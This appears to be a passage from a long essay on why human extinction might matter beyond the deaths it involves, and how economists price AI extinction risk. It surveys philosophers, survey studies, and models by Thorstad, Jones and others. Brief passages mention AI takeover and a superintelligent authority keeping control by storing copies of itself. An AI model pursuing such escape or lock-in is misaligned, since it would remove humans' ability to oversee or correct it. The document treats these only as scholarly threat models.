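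Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one another 80 million. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to think the first difference was greater, but he thought the second was much greater. His reason was that survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time, while the larger war would permanently end humanity.

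### Going extinct and being extinct

Extinction involves a process, in which people die or stop having children, and a state, in which there are no people. The process could be horrible even if nothing were wrong with the state. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, a blog essay, argues that disaster films have confused people about this. The films have to focus on the process, because an Earth without people isn't very entertaining, and so viewers too readily believe that the state is worth worrying about.

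In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield draws a similar distinction without concluding that extinction doesn't matter. If climate change led to famine, war and finally extinction, the last generation would suffer terribly. Their suffering is a reason to spare them the famine and the war, but not to make the species last longer.

In *Human Extinction* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres sorts views about extinction into three classes. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is an additional loss. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if there were no people. Premise 5 is a further-loss view, so anyone who holds either of the other two kinds of view denies it.

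### The lives that nobody would live

Totalists believe that the best outcome has the most total well-being, counting everyone who ever lives and subtracting suffering. To conclude that extinction involves a further loss, they need to assume that a life worth living makes the world better, that it counts equally whenever it occurs, and that most future lives would be worth living. Suppose the survivors of Parfit's smaller war eventually restored the population to eight billion, and it stayed at that level for another 10,000 years, with people living to 80. About a trillion more people would live, more than a hundred for each person the war killed.

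The usual objection to totalism is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Suppose one population has ten billion people with excellent lives, each containing 100 units of well-being, and another has two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each containing one unit. The second population has twice as much total well-being, so totalism implies that it is better, which most people find very hard to believe.

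But the alternatives have problems too. Someone who cares about *average* well-being can avoid the repugnant conclusion, but will sometimes prefer adding one miserable person to adding many people with decent lives. Suppose a million people have lives worth 100 units. Adding one person whose life is worth minus 100 barely changes the average, while adding a million people with lives worth 50 lowers it to 75. Handfield concludes from decades of work on such cases that our intuitions about possible people are inconsistent, and that every coherent theory gives up something attractive. If he is right, the repugnant conclusion counts against totalism but doesn't refute it.

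Parfit's comparison also doesn't require totalism. Handfield identifies a more modest claim that he thinks all credible "optimistic" theories share: if everyone in a population is sufficiently well off, it is better for that population to exist than not. This claim is enough to support a further loss from extinction, beyond the deaths themselves. It doesn't show that the further loss is much greater than 7.92 billion deaths, because it doesn't specify how much better each additional generation makes the world.

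The philosopher Owen Clifton, whose argument Queen's University summarises, raises another difficulty for totalists. A large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, so totalists would have to say that losing the dystopia was worse. But extinction seems terrible if it prevents a utopia, and much less so if it prevents a dystopia. Totalists can answer that this intuition is unreliable because people can't imagine very large numbers, although critics say the same of the intuitions that favour totalism.

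### Why the unborn may have no complaint

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. People who never exist don't miss anything, so their absence is not a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson developed this position in 1967 and summed it up by saying that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. In Parfit's comparison, Narveson's followers would count the additional 80 million deaths and any suffering by the victims as bad, but not the absence of later generations.

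Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it prevents millions of people from existing, it ends rational life and civilisation, it causes pain and death, and it causes psychological trauma. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two as reasons, because only they give an actual person a complaint on that person's own behalf.

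Parfit's reply began with a choice between two ways of storing nuclear waste. The cheap one will kill many people in 300 years, while the expensive one is safe. Over three centuries, the choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people the waste kills would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the cheap policy wasn't worse for them. In a later talk, Parfit said that choosing the cheap policy could clearly still be wrong. He believed its effects would be just as bad as if the same people had existed either way.

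This is a serious problem for strict person-affecting views, but it doesn't show that extinction involves a further loss, because both policies lead to a future with people in it. Someone could agree that any people alive in 300 years should be safe rather than poisoned, and still see no reason to ensure that anyone is alive then.

Another, more technical problem is what the philosopher John Broome calls greediness, which Johann Frick discusses in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). Suppose that creating a happy person, Ann, makes the world neither better nor worse. The worlds with and without her can't be exactly equal in value, because then a world with a very happy Ann would be no better than one with a moderately happy Ann. The two worlds must be too different to rank. But then we could make Ann's world slightly worse by harming Bob, and it might still be neither better nor worse than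 the world without her, so creating Ann would have cancelled out a real harm even though we assumed it made the world no better.

On Narveson's view, if everyone dies, the deaths are terrible but the absence of future people is neutral. That neutral change could cancel out the badness of the deaths in the same way, making extinction no worse than survival. People who adopted the view to count only the deaths would then be unable to count even those. Contractualists have a good reply because they don't have to rank whole futures. For them, killing people is wrong because the people killed have a complaint.

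In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the contractualist position itself. They argue that nothing in the moral theories of Finneron-Burns and Frick rules out an "existential" claim, meaning a possible person's claim to come into existence. The difficulty is that nobody could complain that such a claim had been denied, because only people who exist can complain, and their claim has been met. People who base morality on complaints will probably consider this decisive, while totalists will see it as a reason not to base morality on complaints.

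### Losses that don't depend on adding lives

Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that preventing future people from existing doesn't make extinction wrong, but he believes extinction would involve another loss. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, much as great works of art and wonders of nature are. The right response to such things is to preserve them, not to make as many as possible. Someone who loves the Great Barrier Reef wants it to survive, but doesn't necessarily want ten of them.

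This explains why so many people care about the survival of humanity without feeling obliged to have more children. However, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that such views inevitably conflict with concern for the welfare of future people. Suppose that everyone born in the next thousand years would have a life so bad that they would rather never have existed. Their welfare is a reason to let humanity end, while humanity's final value is a reason to keep it going. If final value outweighs welfare, people have to create a thousand years of misery to preserve the species, but if welfare always outweighs final value, it is unclear how much final value matters. Fanciullo thinks no plausible version of these views can resolve such conflicts. He prefers to appeal to the welfare of future people alone, though he admits that the other views are more plausible at first.

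Frick's supporters could reply that values often conflict. A doctor who cares about both honesty and kindness sometimes has to choose between them, but both still matter. The reply seems fair, though it doesn't give them a rule for how bad the future would have to be to outweigh humanity's final value. That value also gives at most a weak reason to prefer a larger future, since a single town of 10,000 people could preserve humanity for as long as a civilisation of ten billion.

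It also isn't obvious what has this value. Finneron-Burns (2024) notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways, without clear agreement on what it means. It could refer to a biological species, a civilisation, or beings who can reason and care about one another. Each would end under different conditions, and a reason to preserve one might not be a reason to preserve another.

Samuel Scheffler argues that the prospect of human extinction would diminish the lives of people alive today. Suppose you knew that you would live to an ordinary age but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Your own life would be no shorter, but you would probably see much less point in looking for a cure for cancer, reforming a school or writing a history book. Scheffler expects people would react in much the same way if everyone became infertile, even though nobody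 would die early. According to *After the Meteor Strike* in the London Review of Books, his thesis is that what matters most to us is that humanity should have a future beyond our own.

Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, which discusses Scheffler's book, points out that humanity will end eventually and that the only question is how well things go before then. This is a problem if a generation's projects matter only because later people will carry them on. The last generation's projects then won't matter, so the second-to-last generation will be working for people whose lives have no point, and so on back to us.

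Handfield avoids this by assuming that people need others to continue their projects for a substantial but finite time. A cancer researcher, for example, needs perhaps a few decades of successors to find and use a cure. This assumption makes Scheffler's view much more believable. The view then gives each generation a strong reason to postpone extinction beyond the next few generations, but it doesn't support the enormous difference that Parfit claims.

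Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, thinks the fear of pointlessness is greatly exaggerated, even for the last generation. By reasonable standards, a nurse who relieves somebody's pain has done something worthwhile even if nobody is alive a century later. Scheffler links the hope that humanity will continue to certain ways people value things, such as wanting to conserve what they already have. The philosopher Michael Cholbi objects that people who didn't value things in those ways would have at least as much reason to hope for it.

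Extinction might also wrong the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard argued in 2020 that earlier generations gave up their lives and livelihoods for posterity, and that choosing to end humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile, even if everyone alive agreed to it. But many of those sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. Soldiers who died fighting Hitler benefited the generations born after 1945, and extinction next year would not undo that benefit. The argument works better for unfinished efforts, such as the campaign to end slavery everywhere. Even so, people who gave their lives to reduce misery would hardly want their descendants to endure misery for their sake.

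The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978 that humanity's great "biological and spiritual adventure" seems worth continuing, but he considered this a personal preference and not a principle that others had to accept. Many people who are drawn to these arguments may, if they are honest, hold the same view.

### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears, because some generation has to be the last and preventing extinction now only passes the misfortune on to later people. He does think it matters to *us*, and compares imminent extinction to the disappointment of a couple who had planned on having children and find that they can't. People want successors who will value some of what they valued. Lenman considers this desire reasonable, even virtuous, though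 he thinks it can go too far, as when a couple insist on having a child they know will suffer badly.

Like extinction, death is inevitable, but dying at 30 is usually much worse than dying at 80 because it deprives a person of fifty good years. Early extinction might likewise deprive humanity of a long future. The comparison is imperfect because the person who dies at 30 would have enjoyed those years herself. A species doesn't enjoy anything, and the people who would have enjoyed its later centuries would never exist. Totalists and person-affecting theorists disagree about whether those people count, so the comparison can't settle their dispute.

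Handfield finds a subtler flaw. Every possible history has a last generation, but the reasons for and against postponing extinction don't cancel out. Postponing it would benefit the people who would otherwise have been the last, and it wouldn't make things worse for those who become the last generation instead, because they wouldn't exist without the delay. On a person-affecting view, each generation therefore has a reason to keep humanity going and no equally strong reason not to.

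However, Handfield thinks that people's lives will probably eventually become so bad that, from an impartial point of view, it would be better for humanity to end. The last generations would still have their own attachments and projects, so they might have to choose between a future they badly want and an impartial duty not to create it.

### The case for an empty world

The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument depends on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. If someone exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of her pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of her pleasure is not bad because nobody misses it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing (no pain) and no real disadvantage. Benatar concludes that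 people should stop having children and that humanity should gradually die out.

If this were right, a life of eighty wonderful years and one stubbed toe would be worse for a person than never existing. Most people take this as proof that the argument is mistaken. Benatar replies that the asymmetry explains other things they believe, such as that it is wrong to have a child who would live in agony but not wrong to decide against having a child who would be happy.

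Those beliefs have a simpler explanation. A child in agony has a complaint against the parents who knowingly created her, but a child who would have been happy and was never created has no complaint. This explanation does not require the absence of pain to be good even when nobody benefits from it, so it does not imply that existing is always a harm. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on another of his papers, in which he argues that the asymmetry between creating miserable and happy lives does not support the view that people should stop having children.

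Negative utilitarians have a more direct reason to favour an empty world. They want to minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness, and an empty world contains no suffering. Handfield groups them with other pessimistic theories, including the view that a population is only as good as the life of its worst-off member. On that view, having another child can't improve the worst life that has already happened but might produce a worse one, so it is almost always a bad gamble.

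In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would apparently require a ruler to kill everyone if he had a weapon that could do it instantly and painlessly. Some negative utilitarians reply that a real attempt would probably fail and cause enormous suffering. That is true, but it makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on how well the weapon works. Others give suffering extra weight without making it the only thing that matters, or accept strict limits on what anyone may do to prevent it. These positions are much easier to defend, but they no longer imply that extinction would be an improvement.

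Some people favour human extinction for the sake of other species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the activist Les U. Knight founded in 1991, asks people to stop having children, mainly because of the damage humans do to the environment. It relies on persuasion, so its members can consistently oppose any extinction that involves killing.

### Violent and voluntary extinction

Nearly all these philosophers would condemn a war or an AI takeover that killed everyone. They disagree much more about a case in which everyone freely decides not to have children and humanity dies out peacefully about a century later.

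| View | If someone kills everyone | If everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Terrible, mainly because of the lost future | Almost as bad, if the future would have been good |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Terrible, because of the deaths and distress | Wrong only if it harms someone, such as the last people to grow old |
| Frick's final value | Terrible, because of the deaths and the end of humanity | Still a loss, even if nobody suffers |
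| Scheffler's dependence on later people | Terrible, because of the deaths and the abandoned projects | Bad for the last generations, whose work loses much of its point |
| Benatar's anti-natalism | Wrong, because it kills people who want to live | Better than continuing |

The simplest form of negative utilitarianism is the main view that denies human extinction would be bad, and it does so only if the killing is quick and painless. Among other views, the dispute over premise 5 is about *how much* worse extinction is than the deaths it involves. Someone who rejects the premise would consider the biological attack in *AI 2027* only slightly worse than one that left a few thousand survivors, and would see no reason to spend much more on preventing it.

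### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether Parfit was right about what most people think. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and had the smaller one kill 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then chose whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

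The participants were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, and each saw one randomly chosen version of the question. In one version the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it recovered. In the last, the survivors' descendants had a very long future that was "better than today in every conceivable way".

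| Version of the question | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no further detail | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of those who gave the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad*

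Parfit guessed correctly, since only a minority chose the second difference when the question gave no further detail. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths. The zebra version supports this explanation in both countries. The sterility version supports it in Britain, but the American increase was so small that it could have been chance.

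They also think people neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder changed many answers, but half the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still chose the first difference. Some of them may agree with Narveson. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. The same people expected the future to be only about as good as the present, which may help explain why the description of a wonderful future made such a difference.

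Besides promising happier lives, that description also told participants that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". A totalist would care about the happier lives and someone with Frick's view about the lost knowledge and culture, so we can't tell from the result which view the public shares. The result also leaves out anyone who didn't rank the outcomes as expected. Among the Oxford students who saw the plain version, only 65 out of 99 gave the expected ranking.

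Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that the question measures something that matters to people's choices, although it is unclear whether the belief led them to support the cause or resulted from supporting it.

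The original team ran the American and Oxford replications, and there doesn't seem to be an independent one. The closest later work is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the first study and did not repeat the three-outcome question. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of people thought human extinction within about a century would be bad, between 7% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither.

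The American participants also rated possible reasons for their answers. The reasons they rated strongest for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. People thought extinction would be worse if it were painful, but on average they considered even a painless extinction bad.

Most people therefore seem to believe in a further loss, although most don't find extinction uniquely bad. These answers are compatible, because someone can think the end of humanity would be a great loss in itself and still think the deaths of 6.4 billion people would be a greater one. Premise 5 requires only the first belief, while Parfit's conclusion requires the further loss to outweigh nearly all the deaths.

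## How the chance of no future enters calculations

People who agree that extinction would be a great loss can still disagree about how much to give up to make it slightly less likely. Some philosophers multiply the change in risk by the value of everything the future might hold. Economists mostly use methods they developed for climate policy, road safety and bonds, where the chance of no future appears as a discount rate, a risk of death or a reason not to save. The answers range from almost nothing to almost everything humanity has, mostly because of a few differing assumptions.

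### The value of a very long future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It assumes ten trillion stars with ten billion people around each, or 10^23 people at a time. With simulated people instead of biological ones, the estimate is about 10^38 lives per century.

Even on the lower figure, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which gives utilitarians a reason to advance technology quickly. Bostrom concluded that they should still put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could delay settlement by years or decades at most. Losing ten million years out of a billion would lose only 1% of the total, so he judged that cutting existential risk by one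 percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If the future could hold a vast number of people, a tiny change in the risk of extinction seems to matter enormously. If 10^23 people at a time lived to 100 for a billion years, there would be 10^30 lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in a billion billion would then be worth a trillion lives on average, over a hundred times as many as there are people today. The calculation depends on counting lives that never happen as a loss, which people who hold person-affecting views reject.

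### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

Suppose a charity can either save a million people from malaria for certain or fund a plan with a one in 10^20 chance of securing those 10^30 lives. The plan is worth ten billion lives on average, so the calculation strongly favours it. But nobody could tell whether its chance of success was one in 10^20 or one in 10^30, and in the second case it would be worth only one life on average. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of vast gains dominate a decision.

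One way to stop tiny probabilities of vast outcomes from dominating the calculation is to ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in a billion. But if a billion people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, they would all do nothing under this rule, although together they could lower the risk by ten percentage points. Another way is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so that the thousandth galaxy of happy people adds much less than the first, but someone then has to say where the limit is.

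Fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate a decision, is a weaker objection to worrying about AI than it first seems. A 5% risk of catastrophe is not tiny, and a government that acts on it is no more fanatical than a homeowner who buys fire insurance. The objection is much stronger against a speculative project whose supporters can't say how it would help and appeal to 10^30 future lives instead.

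Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, use the same argument to call for more spending on preventing catastrophes. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say that democratic governments can't use it to guide policy, because it also implies that people should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

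Another difficulty, called cluelessness, is that most of an action's effects lie in a future nobody can foresee, and they may be larger than the effects people can see. Some of this uncertainty is harmless. A traffic jam changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, but there is no reason to expect the resulting people to be better or worse than the ones they replace. The uncertainty is harder to deal with when there are serious reasons to expect both good and bad effects. A better method for controlling AI might prevent a takeover, or it might make companies confident enough to build dangerous systems sooner. Ord has a similar worry about asteroid deflection technology, which people could also use to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

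If nobody can tell whether an action raises or lowers the risk, multiplying its effect by 10^30 doesn't help. This is less of a problem for actions whose main effect is fairly clear and near-term, such as keeping an AI model's weights away from thieves. Even then, people can only estimate the effect over the next few years and hope that later effects don't reverse it.

### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

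Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the astronomical numbers don't follow even for someone who counts every future life equally. He starts from a simple model by Ord, in which each century has the same value, v, if humanity survives it, and the same risk of extinction.

Suppose the risk is 20% a century and a century of human life has value v. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this one, has an 80% chance of another v, a 64% chance of a third and so on, which adds up to 5v. Suppose someone then halves this century's risk but can't change the later ones. The chance of surviving this century rises by ten percentage points, so the gain is 0.1 × 5v, or 0.5v. That is the value of half a century of human life, which is enormous but far less than that of 10^30 lives.

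If the risk instead falls to 0.1% a century after this one, surviving this century is worth 1,000v, and the same action gains 100v.

So people who think the risk is high in every century should put a lower value on a given reduction. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.5v if the risk is 2% a century, but only 0.05v if it is 20%, because a later disaster will probably kill the people who escaped this one. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and should spend heavily on surviving it, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does.

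The astronomical case therefore seems to need a time of perils, a period of high existential risk that gives way to very low risk if humanity survives it. The period also has to be short. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a cut in this century's risk from 20% to 10%.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
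| 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 centuries | 4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Later centuries could be worth much more than this one. If people spread through space in all directions, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time, and halving this century's risk would then gain about 300v even if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad doubts that such an expansion would start soon or continue for long. Even this growth couldn't justify Bostrom's figures, because much of the Virgo Supercluster is tens of millions of light years away, and at 20% a century the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about one in five billion.

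### Whether superintelligence would end the time of perils

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds none good enough. The first is that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks its defenders don't explain how that would reduce the risk many times over. For example, if all nations acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's people would care about everyone instead of only its own people, but that would make extinction at most twenty times as important to it.

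The second reason comes from a model by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend more and more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. It also assumes that societies spend their money optimally.

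The third is that people will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six overall. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that a few colonists on Mars could escape a superintelligence that controlled the whole Earth.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that superintelligence could end the time of perils. An authority with AI far beyond any rival's could detect engineered pathogens, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous machine. It could keep doing this for a very long time by using the methods that make lock-in possible, such as storing copies of itself in many places. An intelligence explosion would also fit the requirement that the time of perils be short, since it might compress centuries of dangerous inventions into a few years.

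This argument is better than the other three, but people are also most likely to lose control during those same few years. If several states or companies had superintelligence and none could dominate the others, they might spend centuries inventing weapons faster than defences. The argument also requires the risk after the explosion to be extremely low. If that risk were 1% a century, halving this century's risk would gain 10v, compared with 100v if it were 0.1%.

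Even a modest chance of lasting safety can make reducing risk now much more valuable. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, and it otherwise stays at 20%, halving this century's risk gains about 10v on average, twenty times as much as it would with no prospect of safety. Thorstad is right that a high risk doesn't by itself make prevention astronomically important, but this chance of safety is enough to make it worth several centuries of human life.

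### Extinction as a discount rate

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. They may do this because future people will be richer, because people prefer to have things sooner, or because there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, rejected impatience as a reason to care less about later generations, but kept a discount of 0.1% a year for the possibility of extinction.

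A 0.1% chance of extinction each year adds up to about a 10% chance in a century. At that rate, a benefit that would be worth 100 today counts for about 90 if it arrives in a century and about 37 if it arrives in a thousand years. If the rate never changed, humanity would last another thousand years on average.

The 20% a century in Thorstad's example works out to about 0.22% a year. He points out that people who resist longtermism could rely on this kind of discounting instead of claiming that a life matters less because it comes later, a claim many philosophers find hard to justify. But extinction can't explain the much higher rates economists often use. A discount of 3% a year for extinction alone would imply a 95% chance of extinction within a century.

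A fixed rate is also unsuitable for decisions about AI, because it assumes that the chance of extinction stays the same whatever people do. Charles Jones, the economist who developed the equation for research growth, therefore gives the risk from AI a separate term in his models.

### Trading growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing them all. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to continue. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and people should stop at once.

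As people get richer, they put a higher price on a year of life. In this model, they should stop risking extinction to get richer when that price reaches ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and people should continue for 40 years. They would end up 55 times as rich, but would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

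Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or makes life permanently better. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| What AI brings if it doesn't kill everyone | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and people live to 200 instead of 100 | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
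| Infinite income, and people live to 200 | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to the well-being that money can buy, so even infinite income isn't worth much risk. The benefit of a longer life has no such limit, and people can weigh it directly against the risk of dying. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in 2003 about utilitarians with person-affecting views. He thought that if advanced technology might save people now alive from dying of old age, these utilitarians would have to balance that chance against the danger of a catastrophe, and so might want faster progress than a totalist would.

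This model includes future generations but gives them less weight the later they live. Giving them more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite income and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because there is more to lose. But if AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

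That conclusion is a reason to re-examine the model. Jones notes that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the deaths themselves should accept less risk than the table suggests.

The gamble is also a choice between AI now and AI never, though Jones mentions that it might be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If 1% of people die each year, about as many people would die during a ten-year delay as would be saved by lowering the risk by ten percentage points. A delay that lowered the risk that much could therefore be roughly neutral for people alive today, and much better for anyone who also cares whether humanity continues.

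### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) leaves future generations out of its main calculation. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. For comparison, during the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of people, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by limiting their own activity.

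How much people should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main case, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $13,000 a year per American, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

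He also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the benefits of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Adding a modest concern for future people, equivalent to one more generation the size of the present one, raised the average to 18.4%.

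These figures are much less certain than they look, since nobody knows how far money would reduce the risk. The first few billion dollars might pay for good research and better security, but there may not be enough skilled people or useful projects to spend trillions on. Jones's more cautious calculation assumes only that spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level, and it still justifies spending about 1.8% of GDP. His strongest point, which doesn't depend on premise 5, is that purely selfish people should want to spend a lot on AI safety if they think the risk is around 1% and that money can reduce it.

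### What interest rates might reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using financial markets to find out what investors expect. They argue that expected doom and expected abundance should both raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be ten times richer in 2040 have little reason to save for it and may prefer to borrow, while people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for it. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest.

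In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly risk of extinction, and the growth rate multiplied by γ. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, a γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%. If growth instead rose to 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define the good kind of transformative AI, the rate would be 31%.

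Chow and colleagues tested the part about growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, as well as inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real interest rates tended to precede higher growth. For the part about doom, they relied on other researchers' work on how the risk of death affects saving. In a separate 2023 post, they concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood.

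People may not respond to the risk of extinction as the theory requires. Someone who gives extinction a 30% chance by 2040 still has to plan for the 70% chance that it doesn't happen and she has to repay her debts. In theory the risk should still make her save a little less, but in practice it may not change her behaviour at all. Markets might also fail to correct the mistake. An investor who bets on higher interest rates because she expects extinction profits only if other investors come to agree with her while she still has time to spend the money.

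The link between abundance and higher interest rates is also open to doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of the goods people already buy, or new goods that nobody can buy yet. A person who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2035 might save as much as possible to afford it, which would push rates down. Fear of losing a job to AI could also lower rates by leading people to save more.

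Wanting to be rich when AI arrives could raise interest rates rather than lower them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and the income from that work goes to households according to their wealth at the time. In this model, competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

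Very high long-term interest rates would be some evidence that investors expected AI to change the world, although government borrowing and other causes can also raise rates. High rates would be little help in estimating the chance of extinction, because expecting extinction and expecting abundance would both raise them. Share prices are no clearer a guide, since expected extinction should lower them while expected growth could move them in either direction.

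### Whether survival is enough

Most of these calculations estimate the value of survival and take the quality of the future as given. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future people get if they survive could matter even more. With the economist Philip Trammell, he approximates the value of the future as the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century ("Surviving") multiplied by how good the future would then be, as a share of the best feasible one ("Flourishing").

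In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the future would be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would add 90 percentage points to the value of a future that has an 80% chance of happening, a gain of 72%. Raising the quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

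MacAskill adds that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly organised, so its future may be worse than average. He also thinks fewer people work on flourishing than on avoiding catastrophe, which nearly everyone has selfish reasons to do. He suggests work that might help, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power, giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, and deciding in advance who may use the resources of space.

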